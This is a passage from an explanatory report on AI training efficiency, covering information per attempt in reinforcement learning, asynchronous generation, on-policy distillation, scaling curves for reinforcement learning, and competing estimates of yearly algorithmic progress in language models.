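| Success rate | Chance that all 16 scores are equal | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 1 bit |
| 10% or 90% | 19% | 0.47 bits |
| 5% or 95% | 44% | 0.29 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 85% | 0.08 bits |

A task can become almost useless for training once the model has learned it. This is a problem for developers who want to raise reliability from 99% to 99.9%, because the model learns nothing from most groups of attempts at that level.

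### Bits per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord bases a general argument on the scarcity of feedback. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes some 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a token still supplies about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single bit. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt needs a million tokens.

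In reinforcement learning, sixteen attempts of 10,000 tokens each supply at most 16 bits of information, while the same number of tokens in pre-training would supply about 480,000 bits. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

The 3-bit figure is plausible, but it overstates how much the model can learn from a token. The revised Chinchilla formula gives a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens a loss of 1.97 nats per token, or 2.8 bits. Only about 0.2 bits of that can be reduced, because the rest is unpredictability that no model could remove. On this measure, the gap for attempts of 10,000 tokens is about 2,000-fold instead of 30,000-fold.

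A larger objection is that some bits are more useful than others. Ord grants that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is. Beren Millidge argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that most of the information in pre-training concerns details that have little to do with completing a task, which makes the relevant part hard to pick out. A success signal contains far less information, but all of it concerns the task.

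Millidge's best evidence is a comparison between reinforcement learning and imitation, in which a developer trains a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. Imitation supplies much more information per attempt, yet Millidge reports that it works less well than reinforcement learning, which can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps. He calls his explanation speculative and gives no measurements of his own.

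Both writers expect reinforcement learning to improve particular skills more than general ability. Millidge adds that it needs a strong pre-trained model, because a few bits can adjust existing abilities but can't teach a language from scratch. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, when they trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

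After training, the Qwen model also used fewer kinds of solution per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24 before. But 12.7% of its answers used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those approaches may have been rare in the original model rather than new.

### Asynchronous generation

In asynchronous training, the system updates the model using the attempts that are ready and lets the slow ones continue. Often one group of chips generates attempts while another trains the model. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips for generation.

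Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, measured overall throughput up to 2.12 times that of synchronous training, with generation up to 8.2 times faster. These figures would be consistent if generation had originally taken about 60% of the time and the rest did not get faster. In production, on thousands of chips, generation was up to 6.2 times faster for a 560-billion-parameter model.

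The drawback is that attempts become outdated. By the time a long one finishes, the model may have changed several times, and the update has to improve the current model using an older model's behaviour. Training programs correct for this by weighting each token by

probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the older one gave it 0.1, the token counts double. A few tokens with extreme probability ratios could dominate an update, so developers cap the ratios. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let training run at most eight updates ahead of generation.

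*ReFlow* (2026) found that chips could be idle for up to 60% of a training cycle, but that the benefit of tolerating older attempts soon levelled off. Training on outdated attempts can also lower the improvement from each one, and the speed of learning is that improvement multiplied by the number of attempts processed per second.

Generation and training usually run on different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Even tiny differences can harm training. In one test by Khatri and colleagues, calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the estimated maximum success rate from 52% to 61%. The change made little difference to the same model once they had improved the rest of the method.

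Short attempts also finish first, so they can fill the early batches and train the model to answer too briefly. DeepSeek, which now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning, discards some of these short attempts and ignores tokens that are too old. When an update begins, it pauses unfinished attempts and later continues them with the new parameters, so one attempt can contain tokens from several versions of the model. Meituan avoids this by keeping old versions running until their attempts finish, though this complicates scheduling.

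Some idle time remains under either approach. If generation is slower than training, the training chips still wait, and *TAILROLL* (2026) notes that chips can also run out of work while the system collects a batch. When generation needs more chips, *ROSE* borrows some that normally serve users, which increased average throughput by a factor of 1.31 to 1.46.

### Better tasks and more detailed scores

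Khatri and colleagues tested two ways to deal with uninformative tasks. The first drops groups of attempts that all received the same score, so they don't dilute the update. The second permanently removes a task once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Both raised the level at which performance was projected to level off. Only the second saves compute on generation, because the first discards attempts after the model has made them.

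Tasks that are too hard need a different remedy, because the model may be able to solve them later. DeepSeek has agents build and test new tasks, and a repair agent changes tests that are too easy or too hard.

Scoring intermediate steps could help a model learn more from each attempt. If an agent takes 50 actions and ruins its work with the third, a single low score at the end lowers the probability of all 50, including the good ones. *ToolVerse* (2026) argues that such scores provide too little information about individual actions in long tasks, and rewards each turn instead. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also assigns credit by turn, then distributes it among that turn's tokens.

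The benefit depends on how well the intermediate scores reflect real progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on a travel-planning test was 15.8 percentage points higher than a 3-billion-parameter model's under one reward design, but the gain differed under others. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a finely graded score.

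### Distillation on the model's own attempts

On-policy distillation gets around the shortage of feedback by having the teacher grade every token that the student writes. The score for a token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. Ordinary distillation trains the student only on the teacher's outputs, so the student may not learn how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation gives the student feedback in the situations it reaches itself. The teacher only has to score the student's attempt, which is much faster than generating one.

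Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites figures from the developers of Qwen3. A model that had already learned from a teacher's examples reached 67.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 17,920 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours.

In the company's own test, raising a model with 8 billion parameters from 60% to 70% on the same competition took 9 times fewer FLOP with the method than with ordinary distillation if the teacher's examples already existed, and about 30 times fewer if someone had to generate them. Both figures are extrapolations, because the company did not train the ordinary version all the way to 70%.

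A second experiment is more useful for judging Ord's argument. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach the original one. The original model caught up in fewer than 10 steps and needed 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because it could learn from shorter attempts and smaller batches. Scarce feedback therefore wastes compute, but counting bits alone exaggerates the waste. A score for every token supplies thousands of times more information about a long attempt than a single mark does, yet the saving in compute was far smaller.

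The 50- to 100-fold saving, like DistilBERT's, excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, which distillation can then pass on with little compute, though a developer still has to run the search once.

However, the method can combine the results of many searches. DeepSeek trained separate specialists and used more than 40 teachers in the final stage of training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so that one model could learn from all of them.

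### How performance grows with compute

To find out which methods keep working as compute grows, Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on GB200s. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and set aside 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. They fitted the average success rate R to this curve:

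R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The ScaleRL study first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours. It then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. Most of these variants approached a similar performance ceiling but used compute less efficiently. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences between variants mean little.

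The largest run lasted 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to its first half gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, and the second half followed that curve closely. A power law, the usual shape for pre-training, would have predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data.

With B at 1.70, reaching 90% of the possible gain takes 3.6 times C_mid, and reaching 99% takes 15 times. Going from 90% to 99% therefore takes about three times as much compute as reaching 90%. Beyond that point, a developer gains more by raising the ceiling than by continuing the run.

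Longer attempts and larger batches raised the performance ceiling but slowed early progress, so the worse settings would have looked better in a short test. Using a larger pre-trained model helped even more. The mixture-of-experts model Llama 4 Scout used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the inefficiency of reinforcement learning therefore comes from starting with a weak model.

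Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is more pessimistic about returns. It estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times more compute when a model answers takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin. Khatri and colleagues' fits are better evidence, but their largest run used only about one-seventieth as many chip-hours as Beam's reinforcement learning.

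### Results for long agent tasks

It is less clear whether such curves hold for agents. Cheng and colleagues tested both S-shaped curves and straight lines against the logarithm of compute. How well either predicted later performance depended on the training mixture and the kind of task, so a forecasting method that works for mathematics may not work for coding or planning.

DeepSeek's results show that more training can still improve performance on long tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept improving on several coding tests as reinforcement learning continued, and letting it work with up to a million tokens of text brought further gains on the longest tasks. To go beyond a single run, the company merged models from separate runs and started the next run from the merged model. The published curves measure training in steps, so they don't show how much compute each gain required.

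DeepSeek used standard algorithms and attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to larger, more varied and more reliably checked sets of tasks. Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured the effect of variety more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They trained 849 models of four sizes, varying the number of tasks, tools and databases. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and databases improved the agents more than adding more tasks did.

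## How fast training efficiency has improved

Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. It comes from many small improvements to optimisers and architectures, together with better data and post-training. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train with 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP a year later. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because researchers measure different things.

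Some researchers give a halving time instead:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly gain)

A threefold yearly gain halves the compute needed every 7.6 months, and a tenfold gain every 3.6 months.

### The least compute that reaches a given level

One way to measure software progress is to choose a capability level, such as a test score, and find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Plotting their compute against their release dates gives a falling line whose slope is the rate of progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* used this method for image recognition. Matching AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, took 44 times less compute by 2019, an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year.

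The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the accuracy level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed to label 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, or fell about threefold a year. For 88%, the halving time was 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000-fold a year. The 88% estimate is unreliable because it comes from a line fitted to a few models released close together, which can have almost any slope.

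MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, applies the method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI is a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The yearly efficiency gain was 8.6-fold at a score of 20, 26-fold at 35 and about 30,000-fold at 45. The median across all score levels was 16-fold, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering earlier research, MIRI expects a yearly gain of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

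The 30,000-fold figure is inflated because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute to train Grok 3, the first model in the dataset to score 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that score about a week later with much less compute, which makes it look as if training became that much more efficient in a week. Without Grok 3, the gain at that level is still about 3,000-fold a year. Dropping both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another very compute-heavy model, lowers the weighted average from about 60-fold to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold, so the median is the better guide.

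Two other problems push the efficiency estimates up. The method selects the model that seems to have used the least compute, so an underestimate of compute can set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect. A few underestimates led an early version of the analysis to a figure of about 200-fold. The dataset also lacks compute estimates for many older models, so GPT-4 appears to be the first to reach each of the four lowest levels. Weaker models that used less compute had probably reached some of those levels earlier.

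A comparison of two models from the same developer is easier to check. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on most tests and used roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, training efficiency would improve 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it uses many more tokens per question.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried the same method with a different index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They found gains of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold, but considered the method unreliable and put the result in an appendix.

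### Fitting one formula to many models

The alternative is to fit a single formula that relates compute, release date and performance across many models. The best-known example is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI published in 2024. It adds two factors to the Chinchilla loss formula:

L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

In this formula, q_N and q_D describe how well developers use parameters and text, and both are assumed to grow by a fixed percentage each year. If q_D doubles, a model learns as much from a trillion tokens as it used to from two trillion.

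The researchers fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Epoch AI, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8-fold a year. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings has a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. These figures cover only the pre-training of models that are now old, but they are still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, relies on a 2024 study for its range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

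Loss is hard to compare across newer models, because companies train on different text and seldom publish it. Ho and colleagues therefore used benchmarks, which have the drawback that models soon reach the top score. To get a longer record, they joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer program found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

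The next step separates compute from software:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same, and b measures the quality of the method. The researchers estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within each generation share a training method but differ in size. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so training efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

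The weakest part of the estimate is k, which is based on only 12 models. The Llama 2 models gave k = 0.20 and a gain of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave k = 0.12 and a gain of 20-fold a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold a year. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold a year.

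### Differences between developers

Both formulas compare developers whose methods differ in quality at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how these differences can bias the 2024 estimate in either direction.

If the developers with the best methods also use the most text, the formula attributes some of the gains from their methods to the text and underestimates progress over time. If developers with weaker methods make up for them with more text, the extra text seems to help very little, so the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. In a simulation with a true growth rate of 45% a year, Whitfill found that the first pattern could produce an estimate of 16.5% and the second an estimate of 93%.

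There is some evidence for the second pattern. In controlled experiments, the part of the loss that depends on text falls as D^−0.37, whereas the 2024 fit gave about D^−0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, the estimated growth rate would be about nine times too high, and the corrected figure would be 1.12-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho's paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset.

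Controlled experiments avoid this bias and still find that training efficiency in small models improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a true rate of 1.12-fold is unlikely. The objection is serious, though, and Ho concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that it could be a devastating rebuttal.

### Post-training and reasoning models

Most of these estimates capture post-training poorly, because companies rarely disclose how much compute it takes. A 2023 survey cited by Epoch AI found that a single post-training technique usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. In its safety policy, Anthropic has assumed a threefold gain each year from post-training, but it describes the figure as informal and gives no reasoning for it.

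The largest recent gain came from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times as much pre-training compute. Reasoning models are more expensive to run, which offsets part of this gain.

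A one-time gain raises the yearly rate more when it is averaged over a shorter period. A tenfold gain multiplies the yearly rate by 3.2 when averaged over two years, but by only 1.26 over ten. An estimate that covers just 2023 to 2025, such as MIRI's, will therefore be higher than one that covers a decade, even if both use the same method.

Progress may also have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 points a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, but the trend changed some months before the first of them. The researchers' detection method also found an acceleration in 38% of tests on artificial data that had none.

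In early 2026, Ho reviewed all these estimates and gave a best guess that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho added that this guess might change from day to day. One of the supporting examples is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam questions. Ho calculates that this difference implies an improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

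### Gains that grow with compute

If training efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen almost a million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 nearly six years later. Ho finds such a large gain hard to explain, because both models are transformers with fairly similar designs. Better data accounts for part of the gain. Another explanation is that a few old inventions save more compute as models get larger.

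*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this idea by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text, with a learning rate tuned for each design. In the paper's first version, the transformer's compute advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. The curves fitted in the latest revision explain this growth. If C is training compute, the transformer's loss above an estimated floor of 1.9 falls as C^−0.093, and the LSTM's falls as C^−0.067. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's advantage thus grows as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

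Most other changes had no such effect. Transformers with a 2017-style design improved with compute almost as quickly as modern ones, and the choice of optimiser made little difference to that rate.

The researchers then extended their curves to the size of real training runs. In the latest revision, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, for a run of 1.3×10²² FLOP.

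| Change | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 rule for model size to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| All the others, including mixture-of-experts models | 2.6-fold |

The scale-dependent improvements in the first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Replacing 3.7 with 2.3, the value from the revised Chinchilla constants, would barely change that share.

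This total depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extended the curves to about 10²³ FLOP, more than a million times further, and gave a total of over 20,000-fold. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version gives 6,930-fold, and the latest revision gives 3,360-fold. In that revision, changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% moves the total to either 485-fold or 35,860-fold. The yearly rate is less sensitive, since those totals correspond to 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year. Very little research also exists on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

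The experiments support the general pattern better than any particular total. They mainly imply that small developers gained far less than large ones. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a gain of about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from the first version of that paper, gives a gain of 21,400-fold when compute grows as it did historically and 155-fold when it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

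Other improvements may also depend on scale. The paper treats mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but either would raise the total.

### Progress without new ideas

The usual definition of software progress is ambiguous when efficiency gains depend on scale. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer and developers had only trained larger ones, models would still seem to become more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but by nothing when compared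 with a dense transformer, because the gain over a dense transformer stays at twofold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws out what this does to effective compute. The standard formula multiplies training compute T by the quality of algorithms A, so better algorithms help equally at any scale. The paper contrasts it with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

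With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T grows too. Real progress lies somewhere between the two formulas, but it is hard to tell where from data on past models, because compute and algorithms improved together.

Scale dependence doesn't explain everything either. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before the review, although training compute grew little. Better data and post-training are a more natural explanation for this than an old invention whose benefits depend on more compute.

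### A race at fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, shows how fast training methods improve when the data and model size are fixed. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model with at most about 124 million active parameters on a fixed set of web text, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The starting point was a modern copy of the smallest GPT-2. Every record is published with its code and training curve, so this progress is much better documented than that of commercial developers.

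By 2026, the contestants had reduced the compute needed nearly thirtyfold. The starting recipe dates from 2019, so the gain reflects about seven years of ideas, or about 1.6-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives almost the same rate for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, although it covers different years and includes the invention of the transformer.

Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer FLOP. Faster software and lower precision together sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1, partly because the starting program already used FlashAttention and other fused kernels. The FLOP counts are estimates because the contest ranks entries by time.

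The contest could overstate general progress, because some tricks work only for models of this size or for this dataset. It could also understate progress at the frontier, because it excludes better data and gains that appear only in large models. Adding a rough tenfold gain for better data and better use of it would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

*pretraining progress is mostly data* found that training efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year when both recipes and data changed, about the same as the speedrun's rate with fixed data. The two rates come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much data contributes. The article gives three reasons why its rate is below the threefold a year found in earlier research: its runs were small, its texts were too short to show the value of designs for long ones, and its tests were too easy to show the benefit of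 data that helps with difficult coding or mathematics.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen faster than the FLOP required. According to Karpathy, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat can now match GPT-2's results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for $73. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years.

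*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, suggests how the 600-fold improvement might divide into separate factors. The yearly figures in the table follow from those factors.

| Source of the saving | Over seven years | Per year | Reduces the FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 6-fold | 1.29-fold | No |
| Software that uses the chips better | 2.5-fold | 1.14-fold | No |
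| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold | 1.26-fold | Yes |
| Better data | 8-fold | 1.35-fold | Yes |
| Total | 600-fold | 2.5-fold | |

Only the algorithms and the data count as software progress, and together they account for a 40-fold improvement, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is a plausibility check rather than a measurement, because Byrnes has no experience of training language models and chose factors that seemed reasonable and gave the right total. The 2.5-fold factor for better use of chips has some support from a separate calculation for the largest GPT-2. There, cheaper hardware and fewer FLOP leave a factor of a little over two to explain, although the original costs are so uncertain that the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

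### Why the estimates differ

The table puts the main estimates side by side.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss, with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | Easy tests, recipes and data, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Loss, extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP | 2.1-fold |
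| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | Benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, direct observation | Benchmarks, least compute at each level | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Benchmarks, least compute at each level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The highest figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and can use distillation, though FLOP counts usually leave out some of the compute that distillation requires. The first model to reach a level may also have used far more compute than necessary, as Grok 3 did, which makes the later fall in compute look steeper.

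Progress at the frontier is how much more capable better methods make the best models at a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would require training a huge model with outdated methods and comparing it with a new one. No developer has a commercial reason to do that, so researchers extrapolate from small models. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

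Measured progress is faster on benchmarks than in loss because developers choose data and post-training to improve performance on useful tasks, and sometimes on the tests themselves. Results on these tasks can improve without lowering the average error on ordinary web text. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* quotes Ho's guess that progress in loss alone had been somewhat slower than threefold a year over the previous two or three years. Its own estimate for software progress as a whole is 6.3-fold a year.

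The right figure therefore depends on the question. The rate of 10-fold to 20-fold a year is a reasonable guide to how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model, provided it can learn from that model's outputs. The loss-based estimates of 1.6-fold to 3-fold are a better starting point for estimating how much further the leading developers could get with a fixed amount of compute. Those estimates leave out post-training, so the true figure is probably higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

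### Counting hardware gains twice

Training compute already reflects cheaper chips, more chips and higher MFU. If an estimate of software progress also includes any of these, combining it with the growth of training compute counts them twice.

Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys more chips and finds that communication delays reduce MFU from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. If the number of chips doubled, training compute also doubled. Counting the engineers' fix as a compute multiplier of 1.5 would make effective compute appear to triple, although the model was trained with only twice as many FLOP and no better algorithm.

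New number formats cause the same problem. If a new chip can multiply 4-bit numbers and engineers find a way to train with them, the price per FLOP falls. That should count as either a hardware gain or a software gain, but not both.

### Dario Amodei's estimate

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that gains of this sort had reached about 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a passage in which he describes many small compute multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2 and an occasional one of about 10. If the gains were independent, two multipliers of 2, or eight of 1.2, would be enough to reach 4-fold in a year. In practice it would take more, because such gains overlap.

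Byrnes considers the figure implausible. Over seven years it would compound to a gain of about 16,000-fold, and even Byrnes's more lenient reading of the passage implies at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes can find only about a 10-fold gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and concludes that the rest must come from data, longer texts and a good deal of double counting.

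Amodei, though, offered 4-fold as the current rate and contrasted it with a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. He was describing an acceleration, so the seven-year calculation is not a fair test of his claim. He also sees internal experiments that outsiders don't, and several benchmark estimates for recent years are higher than 4-fold.

The stronger objection is that the 4-fold estimate may double count gains from hardware and efficiency. Amodei noted that the 2020 estimate left these out, which suggests that the 4-fold estimate includes them. Dividing it by Byrnes's yearly factors for cheaper computing and better use of chips leaves about 2.7-fold a year, close to the 2.8-fold in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The difference matters when forecasters multiply the estimate by the growth in training compute, which has been about fivefold a year. Effective compute would grow 20-fold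 a year with the 4-fold estimate and about 14-fold with the 2.7-fold estimate.

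## How much inefficiency is left to remove

Removing every loss in chip speed, reliability and allocation would give a developer about 28 times as much training compute for its final runs, but a realistic gain is closer to three times. The possible improvement in how much a model learns from each FLOP is much harder to estimate. People learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model reads, so there may be much better methods, but researchers disagree about how much of that difference a better algorithm could remove.

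### The room left in each loss

The table starts from the 100,000-chip example and assumes that 10% of R&D compute goes to final runs, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Each gain is relative to the current value.

| Loss | Present value | Practical target | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow chips (MFU) | 40% | 60%: 1.5 times | 100%: 2.5 times |
| Failures (productive time) | 90% | 98%: 1.09 times | 100%: 1.11 times |
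| Share for final runs | 10% | 20%: 2 times | 100%: 10 times |
| Model size | Half or twice the best size | Best size: 1.15 to 1.26 times | The same |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Muon or SOAP: 1.1 to 1.4 times | Unknown |
| Architecture | One parameter in 8 active | One in 30: 2 times | Unknown |
| Training data | A standard 2024 filter | Better selection: 1 to 2.5 times, depending on the test | Unknown |
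| Reinforcement learning, idle chips | Synchronous generation | Asynchronous generation: about 2 times | No idle chips |
| Reinforcement learning, feedback | One score per attempt | Scores for single steps: gain varies | Unknown |

An MFU of 60% would be slightly higher than the best published runs, which reached 54–56% and all trained dense models. Large mixture-of-experts runs are closer to 20%, so in theory they could become up to five times faster, but much of that gain is unachievable as long as chips have to wait for tokens to travel between experts. Matrix multiplication on an H100 reaches at most about 80% of the chip's rated speed, which reduces the largest realistic speedup in the example from 2.5 times to 2 times.

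At present cluster sizes, there is little room to increase the share of time spent productively, since ByteDance has reported up to 97%. Better recovery software matters more for clusters of 100,000 chips, which could otherwise lose half their time.

Doubling the share of compute for final runs from 10% to 20% reduces the compute for experiments by only a ninth. If methods improve threefold a year, and this progress, on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to experiment compute, the lost discoveries would cancel the gain from doubling after almost six years. A developer that went from 25% to 50% would lose a third of its experiment compute, and the gain would be gone in less than two years. Larger final runs also require larger tests beforehand, so the true loss is probably greater. The table covers only R&D chips, because moving the chips that serve users into training would reduce a developer's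 revenue.

The architecture row uses a rough estimate from *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* that a model needs a third of a dense model's compute if it activates one in 8 of its parameters, and a sixth if it activates one in 30. Kimi K2 already activates about one in 32 and Beam about one in 21, so their developers have made most of this gain. Some developers also choose a model smaller than the best size because it takes less compute to run.

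For optimisers, one experiment has tried to find out how much room is left. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested an idealised method that also uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The update is

w ← w − H⁻¹g

where w holds all the parameters, g is the gradient and H is a matrix that describes the curvature. For their largest model, with 150 million parameters, H would have more than 20 quadrillion entries. The researchers avoided storing it by building a simplified version of the model and its loss at each step and using Muon to search for the best move on that. Their method reached the target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP. A version that ignored interactions between layers took 78.

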